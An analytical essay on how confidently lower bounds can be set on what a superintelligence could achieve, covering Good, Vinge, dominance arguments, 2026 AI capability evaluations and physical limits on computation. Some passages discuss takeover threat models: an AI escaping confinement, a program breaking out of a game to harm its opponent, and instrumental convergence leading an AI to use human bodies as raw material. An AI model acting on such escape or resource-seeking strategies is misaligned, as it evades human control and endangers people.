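# Lower bounds on what a superintelligence could achieve, and how confidently they can be set

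## What a lower bound claims

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A lower bound on what it could achieve is a claim that it could do at least some stated thing, such as cure diseases, build industries in space, or overpower the people who made it. The claim leaves open what the system would choose to do and how much more it could do. It is more modest than a detailed account of the system's abilities, which would be out of reach if the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was right that ordinary extrapolation fails once smarter-than-human minds exist.

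Much of the later discussion starts from an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

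These sentences mix claims of different strength. The claim that the machine could design better machines follows almost from the definition, but Good compared the machine with any single person, and it takes large teams to design computers. How fast the improvements would come is a separate question. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the same essay, Good also called it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did. The missed date counts against Good as a forecaster, but it does not affect the conditional argument that such a machine, if it existed, could design better ones.

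### Four kinds of statement

Suppose that A is the set of all results that a given mind could bring about with given resources.

An **upper bound** is a claim that A contains nothing beyond some limit, usually one from physics or mathematics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples that would hold for any intelligence: the conservation of energy and the Carnot limit on the share of heat an engine can turn into work.

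A **lower bound** is a claim that A contains at least some result x. One way to support it is an existence proof, an actual case showing that something is possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses algae as an existence proof. Algae are about a micron wide, run on sunlight, and can double their numbers in less than a day. Tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves are therefore possible, and the example gives no reason to think algae are the best that anyone could make.

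A **forecast** is a claim that something will happen, often by a certain date. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She expects that a year or two after taking over invention, superhuman AI agents will likely have developed technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology.

A **scenario** is a story about one way events could go. Its author adds details to make it concrete, but need not believe they will come true. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable.

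Different evidence refutes each of the four. One working counterexample refutes an upper bound, and a dated forecast fails if the date passes without the predicted event. To refute a lower bound, a critic has to show that x is out of reach. The bound still holds if someone discovers something better, or if everyone concerned decides to do nothing. The most damaging confusion is between a lower bound and a scenario. A critic who finds a flaw in a story about how an AI might get hold of a laboratory has refuted that story, but the bound stands as long as some other route leads to the same result. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of relying on a vivid story with no visible flaw, which is poor evidence that any route exists.

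A lower bound on ability is often stated as an upper limit on time or cost. For example, "It could do this in ten years or less" is a lower bound on ability, because a faster system would satisfy it too.

### Five steps from possible to actual

Claims about future technology differ in how much they assert. For a crewed base on Mars, they climb as follows:

1. Physics permits a crewed base on Mars.
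2. A working design for the base exists in principle.
3. A given AI could find such a design and build the base.
4. The AI could do so within a stated time, say ten years.
5. The AI will in fact do so.

Each claim includes the ones before it and adds a premise, so we can't be more confident in it than in the one before.

The claim that physics permits the base requires only that the known laws hold on Mars and that none of them rules the base out. None seems to do so. Sunlight reaches the surface, the planet has water ice and carbon dioxide from which a crew could make oxygen, and robotic craft have made the journey many times. Physics does rule out some versions of the plan, such as getting a crew there in under three minutes, because light takes about that long even when the planets are closest.

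A design in principle requires that the parts work together. Each problem of a Mars base might have a solution on its own while no arrangement solves all of them at once. Thicker radiation shielding adds mass, more mass needs more fuel, and a heavier lander is harder to slow down in thin air. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. The claim that a design exists in principle can be true even if nobody has the finished blueprint, but somebody has to give reasons for thinking that a blueprint exists. Exploratory engineering, the design of devices that nobody can yet build, is one way to supply those reasons.

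The third claim shifts from the base to its builder, and adds premises about what the AI knows, how much computing power it has, and what it can get done in the physical world. The sentence "a superintelligence could build a Mars base" covers very different cases, from a million AI workers with full use of the existing space industry to one system that can only exchange text with a few engineers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, complains that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies are. It proposes that analysts define one technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate the time or resources that this AI would need. They might assume, for example, that each AI can replace a remote human worker while running on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and that a certain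 number of these AIs can use certain machines.

That procedure exposes disagreements that would otherwise stay hidden. In the discussion around *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay on self-replicating machines, one commenter accepts that advanced biological or molecular machinery is feasible as engineering, but suggests that the first superintelligences, on the hardware available at the time, might not be clever enough to design it. They would then have to wait, perhaps for many years, for much more computing hardware. This objection applies only to what a given AI could do and how soon, not to the first two claims.

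With a time limit, what an AI can achieve also depends on the slowest step. Earth and Mars line up for an economical flight about every 26 months, so ten years allow four or five launch opportunities, and the outward trip takes more than half a year. If a fault in the life support shows up only on Mars, the repair may have to wait for the next launch opportunity, however quickly the AI works out what went wrong. Experiments can cause similar delays. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that this applies to molecular machines, because most of what an AI would have to learn about them is specific to them and can't be learned from unrelated experiments. The post also argues that people who wanted to delay the building of such machines could probably do so by years, given some cooperation from the rest of the world, though it does not deny that an AI could build them eventually.

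Cotra's forecast extends to the last claim, and most of the dispute about it concerns the fourth. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automated all AI research. But a timetable of a year or two for near-light-speed spacecraft requires that a shortage of skilled workers be the main obstacle, and Epoch AI doubts that anyone has shown this. It also thinks a plausible engineering pathway, given enough resources, is easier to establish than a date.

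### Ability and motive

An AI's ability to build the Mars base within ten years would not guarantee that anyone will ever live there. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the missing step with a deliberately silly example in his 2006 chapter on AI and global risk, which LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes. Someone reasons that the size of the cheesecake you can make depends on your intelligence, that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The first two statements may well be true, but the conclusion also requires that the superintelligence would want to make giant cheesecakes, which does not follow from its ability to make them.

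Several premises could explain why an AI able to build a Mars base would build one. The AI might value human settlement of other planets or have some other aim that a base would serve. It might also do what its owners tell it, in which case the premise is about the owners. In each case, the aim must also take priority over rival uses of the same resources, and everyone with the power to stop the project must let it proceed.

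This objection applies equally to hopeful and frightening predictions. The philosopher Colin Allen, in his commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, applies the cheesecake warning to anyone who predicts strongly utopian or strongly dystopian results from superhuman AI. "It could cure every disease" and "it could kill everyone" are both claims about ability, so writers who expect either outcome have to argue for it on other grounds.

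Many of them do. Caplan (2016), an economist who doubts the more alarming predictions, reproduces two of the premises that Yudkowsky put to him. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence can serve any compact goal, so an AI is not automatically nice. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, an AI need not hate people to hurt them. A machine that wants only paperclips could use the atoms in human bodies to make more. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge. Orthogonality alone yields no specific predictions, since it only widens the range of goals that an AI might have. Instrumental convergence does yield predictions, because it implies that AIs with very different goals would all seek matter and energy. But it gives little support to the example here, since an AI that went to Mars for raw materials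 would have no obvious use for a crew.

Yudkowsky's own record shows how insecure premises about goals can be, since his view of what a superintelligence would want changed far more than his view of what it could do. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) was confident that a self-improving AI would pass human ability and go on to powerful new technology, but he was at a loss about its motives. He listed sixteen reasons why superintelligences might leave the human world alone or have little to do with it, including that they might go somewhere better. He then reduced humanity's prospects to whether superintelligences would still need atoms for anything, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force, and he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions. He also rated it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence could keep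 arbitrary goals, a view close to the opposite of the orthogonality thesis that he later pressed on Caplan.

An AI might also have its own reasons to hold back. In the discussion around *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, the commenter who doubted the first superintelligences' design skill adds that a stronger successor would be about as dangerous to early AIs as to humans. Early AIs that saw this might use their influence to slow further progress, and technologies that a later system could easily build would then go unbuilt for years.

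### Two meanings of "conservative"

People who set lower bounds and people who design safeguards both often call their assumptions conservative, but they mean opposite things by it. Yudkowsky (2001) illustrates this with a toll bridge in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. An accountant worried about a revenue shortfall conservatively assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across and pay. An engineer worried about the bridge collapsing assumes that ten times as many as expected will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

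Yudkowsky applied the distinction to AI in a list of paired assumptions, which included these:

| Question | Cautious forecaster | Cautious safety planner |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the AI take to pass far beyond human ability? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
| Does it need people? | Yes, it must cooperate with humans to succeed | No, it has advanced nanotechnology of its own |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Yes, someone can always switch off the first version | No, the first version must contain no fatal error |

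The right-hand column lists assumptions for planning, not predictions. A planner adopts them because safeguards that hold against the stronger AI will probably hold against the weaker one, and the reverse is much less likely. To show why the stakes matter too, Yudkowsky compares an AI that controls traffic and could affect a few million lives to one that could affect billions. If the second puts a thousand times as many lives at risk, a 0.1% chance of it carries the same expected loss as the certainty of the first (0.001 × 1,000 = 1). He did not want to follow such arithmetic strictly, but he still concluded that planners should weigh a scenario's stakes as well as its probability. He also saw that the method has a limit, because an engineer can always choose assumptions so harsh that no design would pass.

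Yudkowsky thought the rapid rise of a very powerful AI was both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to plan for. Readers have to check which of these he is claiming, because a good reason to prepare for something isn't necessarily a good reason to expect it.

A lower bound should assume a modest AI, familiar physics and slow construction, so that "at least this much" remains true if some of the estimates turn out too optimistic. These cautious assumptions make the bound a poor guide to how much time there is to prepare. For example, a lower bound might put a Mars base within ten years, using slow assumptions throughout. A safety planner who must have protections in place before an AI can operate beyond Earth cannot count on having ten years, because the real figure may be much smaller.

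## What can be known about a mind smarter than ours

The hero of Vernor Vinge's short story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a surgically altered chimpanzee who has a wireless brain link and is as intelligent as a human, according to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*. The important sequel would have been about the first human to receive such an enhancement, but Vinge never wrote it. He explained why in *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates to 1987. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge had extrapolated a technology in the ordinary way, but the method stopped working once it led to a character smarter than he was.

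In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected smarter-than-human minds to appear between 2005 and 2030. He called their arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future". If nobody can predict anything past that point, any lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve is guesswork.

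Vinge himself did not go that far. In the same essay he predicted that superhuman minds would speed up progress, that people could not keep one confined for long, and that competition would keep the work going even if every government feared the result. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, which involves more than speed. He found the strong kind hard to describe, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He thought most speculation relied on the weak kind but the strong kind was the better guide to the future. For setting a lower bound, the weak kind is more useful, because people have already done, more slowly, the kinds of things a fast human-like mind could do.

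Vinge narrowed his claim further when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. He reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said the shape of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted", though he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. The economist Robin Hanson, who had tried to focus the debate on Vinge's analysis, gave up in some exasperation. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" just that big changes will come when there are superhumans.

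A "less understandable" mind may still be partly understood. In the same debate, Hal Finney discussed the popular comparison of people facing a superintelligence to insects facing people. He pointed out that insects predict us rather well at the level of detail that matters to them. A butterfly avoids large animals, which is a successful prediction because some of the people it meets would try to catch it. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around us without any idea of what we are doing. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple aspects of what far greater minds do. But the comparison overstates how well placed we are to do so, because natural selection fitted insects to large animals over countless encounters, and nobody has yet encountered a superintelligence.

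### Unsure of the move, sure of the winner

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its move in every position, since they could then have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves, and they weren't good enough to beat him. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the general rule that where a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

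Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they had good grounds to expect that it would beat nearly anyone. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty. As a player gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure of how the game will end.

You can be sure of a result without being sure of the moves that lead to it, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random, using your probabilities. You have the same expectations for any single move by either player, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

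A simpler game shows where the difference comes from. On each of ten turns, a player chooses between a left and a right door. One is safe and the other loses the game. You cannot tell which is which, but an expert can. You would give each door a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, just as you would for someone who tosses a coin. Yet the expert is certain to get through all ten turns, while the coin-tosser's chance is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. You are unsure of the expert's choice only because you are unsure which door is safe. The expert's choices are correlated with the safe door, unlike the coin-tosser's, but your probabilities for left and right don't include that correlation.

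If you could work out which door is safe, you would predict the expert's choice with certainty, and a lottery run on your predictions would also choose the safe door every time. Likewise, a reasoner with unlimited computing power could run Deep Blue's whole program and give its actual next move a probability of 100%, which would make RandomBlue a perfect copy of Deep Blue. Two players can look the same move by move but differ in their results only to observers who, like all humans, cannot compute every consequence of what they know.

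You would also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which player made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you gave a 1% chance, it has rated that move above all those that looked better to you, so you suspect that you have missed something. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a blunder at random, and you expect to win sooner.

One reader of the Arbital entry correctly objects that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Vinge's Principle therefore concerns prediction within a limited time, without running the smarter agent.

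Unpredictability alone does not show intelligence. The online essay *more on predicting agents* treats relative intelligence as the ability of one agent to predict another. A commenter in the discussion around it points out that by this standard nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator. Another notes that you can predict people without performing as well as they do. Suppose Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence, and both know it. Each can predict what the other will do and still think their own approach is better, and one of them may be wrong. Similarly, someone who could predict Deep Blue's moves would benefit only if they trusted those moves enough to play them.

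### Closed games and open worlds

An adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so even a superintelligence can do no better than draw against that adult. Some tasks outside games have similarly low limits on performance, so a smarter agent will not necessarily get a better result.

The rules of a game limit a player only while it can't act outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical program that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent, instead of looking for a better square. The example is far-fetched, but every game is played in a world much more complicated than the game itself.

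An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot survey the options open to it. In the strong form, they would not recognise its solution as a solution even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running cold river water over surfaces near it. But they would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works.

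An option that nobody has thought of can make an upper bound too low, but it can't make a lower bound false, because it adds to what an agent can do and takes away none of the options people already know about. An eleventh-century scholar who assumed that river water was the best possible way to cool a house would have set an upper bound far too low. But the claim that later people could cool a house at least as well as river water does would still have been true after the air conditioner was invented.

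### When nobody knows the goal

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that we will lack this knowledge with advanced AI. If a system's goal is a summary of what it tends to do, we have to predict its behaviour before we can state its goal. If the goal is something the system picked up in training, we may misread it. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze. When it is released into the world with a pot of red paint, it paints the ground, because the goal it had learned was red floors, not solving mazes. They concede that we would know the goal if engineers wired it in directly, but they see no prospect of building general AI that way.

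They add an argument that no simple procedure could certify a highly intelligent system as safe. They hold that no thinker can know for certain how its own deliberation will end without going through it. If a simple safety test existed, the system could run it on itself and skip the deliberation, so no such test can exist. They defend the premise about deliberation as intuitively plausible and do not derive it from anything more basic. The premise also concerns only certainty, and most people can say with great confidence, before giving it any thought, that they will not decide to burn down their house tonight.

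The objection about goals is the more serious of the two. To be confident that Deep Blue would win, its programmers needed to know both how strong it was and that it was trying to win. We may not know what a superintelligence is trying to do, and this weakens predictions of what it will bring about. A lower bound concerns only what it could achieve, but must therefore rest on something other than the system's goals.

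### The dominance argument

That support usually comes from a comparison with a weaker agent, in what we can call a dominance argument. Let X be some achievement:

1. A weaker agent can achieve X with certain resources in a certain time.
2. The stronger agent is at least as good as the weaker one at every skill that X requires.
3. The stronger agent has the same resources and the same time.
4. So the stronger agent can achieve X.

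We can set a lower bound on what a stronger agent could achieve without knowing how it would act, because it could always do what a weaker agent would have done. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* applies this to an AI that is "efficient" relative to human civilisation, meaning roughly that no human can foresee a mistake it will make. Such an AI could use at least any tactic a human can think of.

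Epoch AI uses the argument against critics who say that we can't foresee what a superintelligence would do, just as a chess beginner can't foresee a grandmaster's moves. If someone could show that a billion AIs, each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could surely do it too. The analyst only has to model a huge amount of expert labour, which is far more familiar than superintelligence. Because it assumes so many AIs, the argument also covers projects too big for any single person, which Good's definition did not.

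The inference works in only one direction. If the billion experts could not build nanotechnology, smarter AIs might still succeed. Epoch AI claims only that a negative result would show where people disagree.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in the 1998 email debate, defending what he called a "least-case argument". He had imagined AIs no cleverer than people, which need two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster machines the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or four years, by which time computing speed has become infinite. Yudkowsky conceded that this could not happen and said he had meant only to illustrate feedback from deliberately modest assumptions. Hanson objected that the scenario was modest about the AIs' intelligence but not about what their work would yield, because it assumed that doubling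 the computing power devoted to research would halve the time to the next doubling. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and he did not expect that twice as many computer researchers would halve it either.

The premise about the weaker agent is safest when X has already happened. People have eradicated smallpox and landed on the Moon, so we know without any calculation that both are achievable. For molecular nanotechnology, the argument depends on Epoch AI's condition "if you could show", which nobody has met.

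The premise about resources is easy to overlook because people take their own resources for granted. The Apollo programme employed some 400,000 people at its height and could draw on factories, launch sites and the authority of a government. An AI that can only exchange text with a few engineers has none of these, however clever it is. It may also face resistance that a human would not. A supplier that ships laboratory equipment to a chemist may refuse the same order, or call the authorities, if it knows that the customer is a superintelligence. A weaker agent may therefore have an advantage in tasks that other people could block, because nobody is afraid of it.

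The remaining premise is about skills. Epoch AI writes "virtually all cognitive tasks", and the usual definition of superintelligence includes the phrase "nearly all". Both phrases allow exceptions. If X requires a skill that is one of those exceptions, the argument fails, however far ahead the stronger agent is in the rest. A commenter on the Arbital page complains that writing about advanced AI often switches between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The dominance argument cannot be applied to the second kind until someone has checked the particular skills X requires.

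### Uneven abilities in present systems

No existing AI is a superintelligence, but existing AIs are the only artificial minds with broad abilities that anyone can test, and those abilities can be very uneven. By autumn 2026, the best of these AIs solved nearly every problem in some collections of very hard mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, partly explains this unevenness. In mathematics and coding, a computer can check answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as when choosing a new research direction.

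AI abilities differ in reliability as much as in subject matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task an AI can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate this time for many tasks, then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve for each AI that gives its probability of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always much shorter. In February 2026, METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR later lowered the first figure to about 12 hours, but the gap remained large.

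Which figure matters for a lower bound depends on what happens after a failure. If someone can recognise a failed attempt and easily try again, a 50% success rate can be enough, because five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5^5). But if a project has ten stages that must all work the first time, an 80% success rate at each stage gives only an 11% chance of finishing (0.8^10), and a 50% rate gives about one in a thousand.

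Reading the February curve at 95% would give a horizon of only about three minutes, but the curve may not be reliable enough to support that estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AIs. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

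Companies have begun to publish figures from their own research work, which is messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI calls these estimates a partial picture. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AIs can do in practice. He finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. His objection is to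 such extrapolation, and it is consistent with the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on research judgment. The study took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other called for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted from what the model was built to handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' results as if they were conference submissions.

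The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both papers still earned clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from hypotheses much like the human authors', then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Their own reviewing program never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have rethought the work. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings.

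Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written the text. They had also already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to other approaches. But METR's newer work supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results from an expanded set of tasks, some of which call for judgment, according to Newsroom America. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

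A billion copies of Claude Opus 4.8 would therefore not be equivalent to the billion experts in Epoch AI's argument. More copies would run more experiments, but they would all share the same weakness in deciding which experiments are worth running, much as speed alone would not give Vinge's dog human insight. This doesn't refute the dominance argument, because a future system might satisfy its premise about skills, but an AI's brilliance at mathematics is no evidence that it does. Using the argument requires comparing the two agents on each skill that X requires.

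People can also fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. A team of researchers that adds an AI can ignore it wherever it doesn't help, so the team should lose little compared with working alone. Anthropic seems to have gained a good deal this way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. But a mixed team's results don't set a lower bound on what an AI could do alone, and the team can go no faster than its human members at the work it leaves to them.

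### What demonstrated performance guarantees

If a system has done X in a fair test, then physics permits X, a workable method exists, and the system can carry it out. Without the test, each of these claims would need its own argument, which could be wrong. A result that other people can reproduce is more secure than any calculation about a future machine.

Tests can still mislead. Kirgis and colleagues chose unpublished questions so that the agents could neither find the answers online nor remember them from training. They are wary of claims that rest on an AI-written paper getting through anonymous peer review, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.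 Secrecy can also force outsiders to trust an evaluator's conclusions without seeing the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the conclusion for themselves.

A fair demonstration also sets the lowest of the bounds, because it covers only what somebody has already tried with the systems, money and time available. In the NeurIPS experiment, the researchers tried to get the best out of the agents, even giving them an extra day, but the agents still left much of their budget unused. Better instructions or a newer model might have got further. A failed test shows that one arrangement failed on one occasion, so it doesn't set an upper bound on what the same system could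 do under another.

Expert predictions are a poor substitute for testing what AI agents can do. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators predicted how it would go. They were right to doubt the agents' research. They gave the agents a median 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance, and neither paper earned one. But they were wrong about the practical work. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, and the agents overcame all but one of the obstacles they met.

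Results from present systems support a lower bound on a superintelligence only if the superintelligence keeps those systems' abilities. The simplest way to ensure this is to let it run the older systems as tools. A superintelligence that was poor at a certain kind of algebra could use a 2026 program for it, provided it had the hardware to run the program and enough judgment to know when to use it.

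## Physical limits on computing and the room above the human brain

A superintelligence would need hardware, and physics limits what any hardware can do. Erasing information takes energy, the available energy limits the number of operations per second, and the available space limits how much information can be stored. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that a machine could outdo the human brain. The evidence for that comes mostly from the brain and from what software can do that brains can't.

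### The cost of erasing a bit

To erase a bit is to set it to 0, whatever it was before. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the bit whether it used to be a 0 or a 1. But the laws of physics never merge two distinct states of an isolated system into one, so the difference has to go somewhere else. If it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it counts as heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the smallest possible amount:

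E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so a device with the same power could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, the minimum energy per bit is a hundredth as large.

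The limit applies only to operations that lose information. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, recounts that John von Neumann wrongly guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. NOT swaps 0 and 1, so a machine can undo it, and it has no minimum energy dissipation. AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A machine that keeps only the output loses the information about which pair it was.

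In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any computation in steps that it can undo. Such a reversible computer would need some extra memory and time, but it would avoid most, though not all, of the energy needed to erase information. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, points out that correcting an error turns several faulty states into one correct state, which destroys information. A computer that takes in data from an unpredictable world also has no sure way to undo what it has taken in.

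### Speed and memory

Energy also limits speed. By the Margolus-Levitin theorem, a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that is perfectly distinguishable from the first. (ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.) Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so Lloyd concludes that a computer can carry out at most

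2E/πħ

operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass is used as energy, E = mc² gives 9.0 × 10^16 joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This figure is less certain than it looks. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical systems whose computing speed has no maximum for a given energy. He argues that a maximum requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast information can travel. According to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017), physicists have also largely disputed an earlier limit of this type, which Hans Bremermann derived from the uncertainty principle. Landauer was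 wary of such results in general, and Sandberg quotes him as objecting to people publishing formulas that anyone can write on a napkin.

The third limit, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, applies to memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πER/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a sphere of one litre, which has a radius of about 6.2 cm, that comes to 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Other limits apply long before this one. Using a formula of Lloyd's, Sandberg calculates that a kilogram of light in a litre could hold no more than 2.1 × 10^31 bits. He also cites an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for a molecular memory that nobody has built, with about ten atoms per bit. It would hold some 5 × 10^24 bits per litre. The Bekenstein limit is valid for that litre too, but it is more than 10^17 times too high to tell an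 engineer anything useful.

### Delay and heat in very large computers

Sandberg's paper is about computers the size of planets, which enthusiasts call "Jupiter brains". One obstacle is the time signals take to cross the machine. He measures this delay by dividing the machine's length by the distance a signal travels in one basic step of computation. For a brain 0.1 metres long, with signals travelling at 100 metres a second and steps lasting a thousandth of a second, the ratio is about 1.

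A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could therefore stretch across 30,000 km before light-speed delays slowed it down. If the same mind ran a million times faster, the limit would shrink to 30 metres. A larger mind could still work if its parts did most things locally and only the slowest decisions involved the whole, much as people pull a hand away from a flame before they feel the pain.

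The other obstacle is heat. A bigger ball has more volume for each square metre of surface, so it gets hotter as it grows. For a solid ball that cools only by its own glow, the largest possible radius is

r = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^-8), T is the highest temperature the material can stand and P is the heat produced per cubic metre. At 1,000 K, a ball that produced heat as densely as brain tissue does, about 15,000 watts per cubic metre, could have a radius of only 11 metres. Sandberg notes that a ball is the worst possible shape for this. Pipes and large radiators would allow a far bigger machine.

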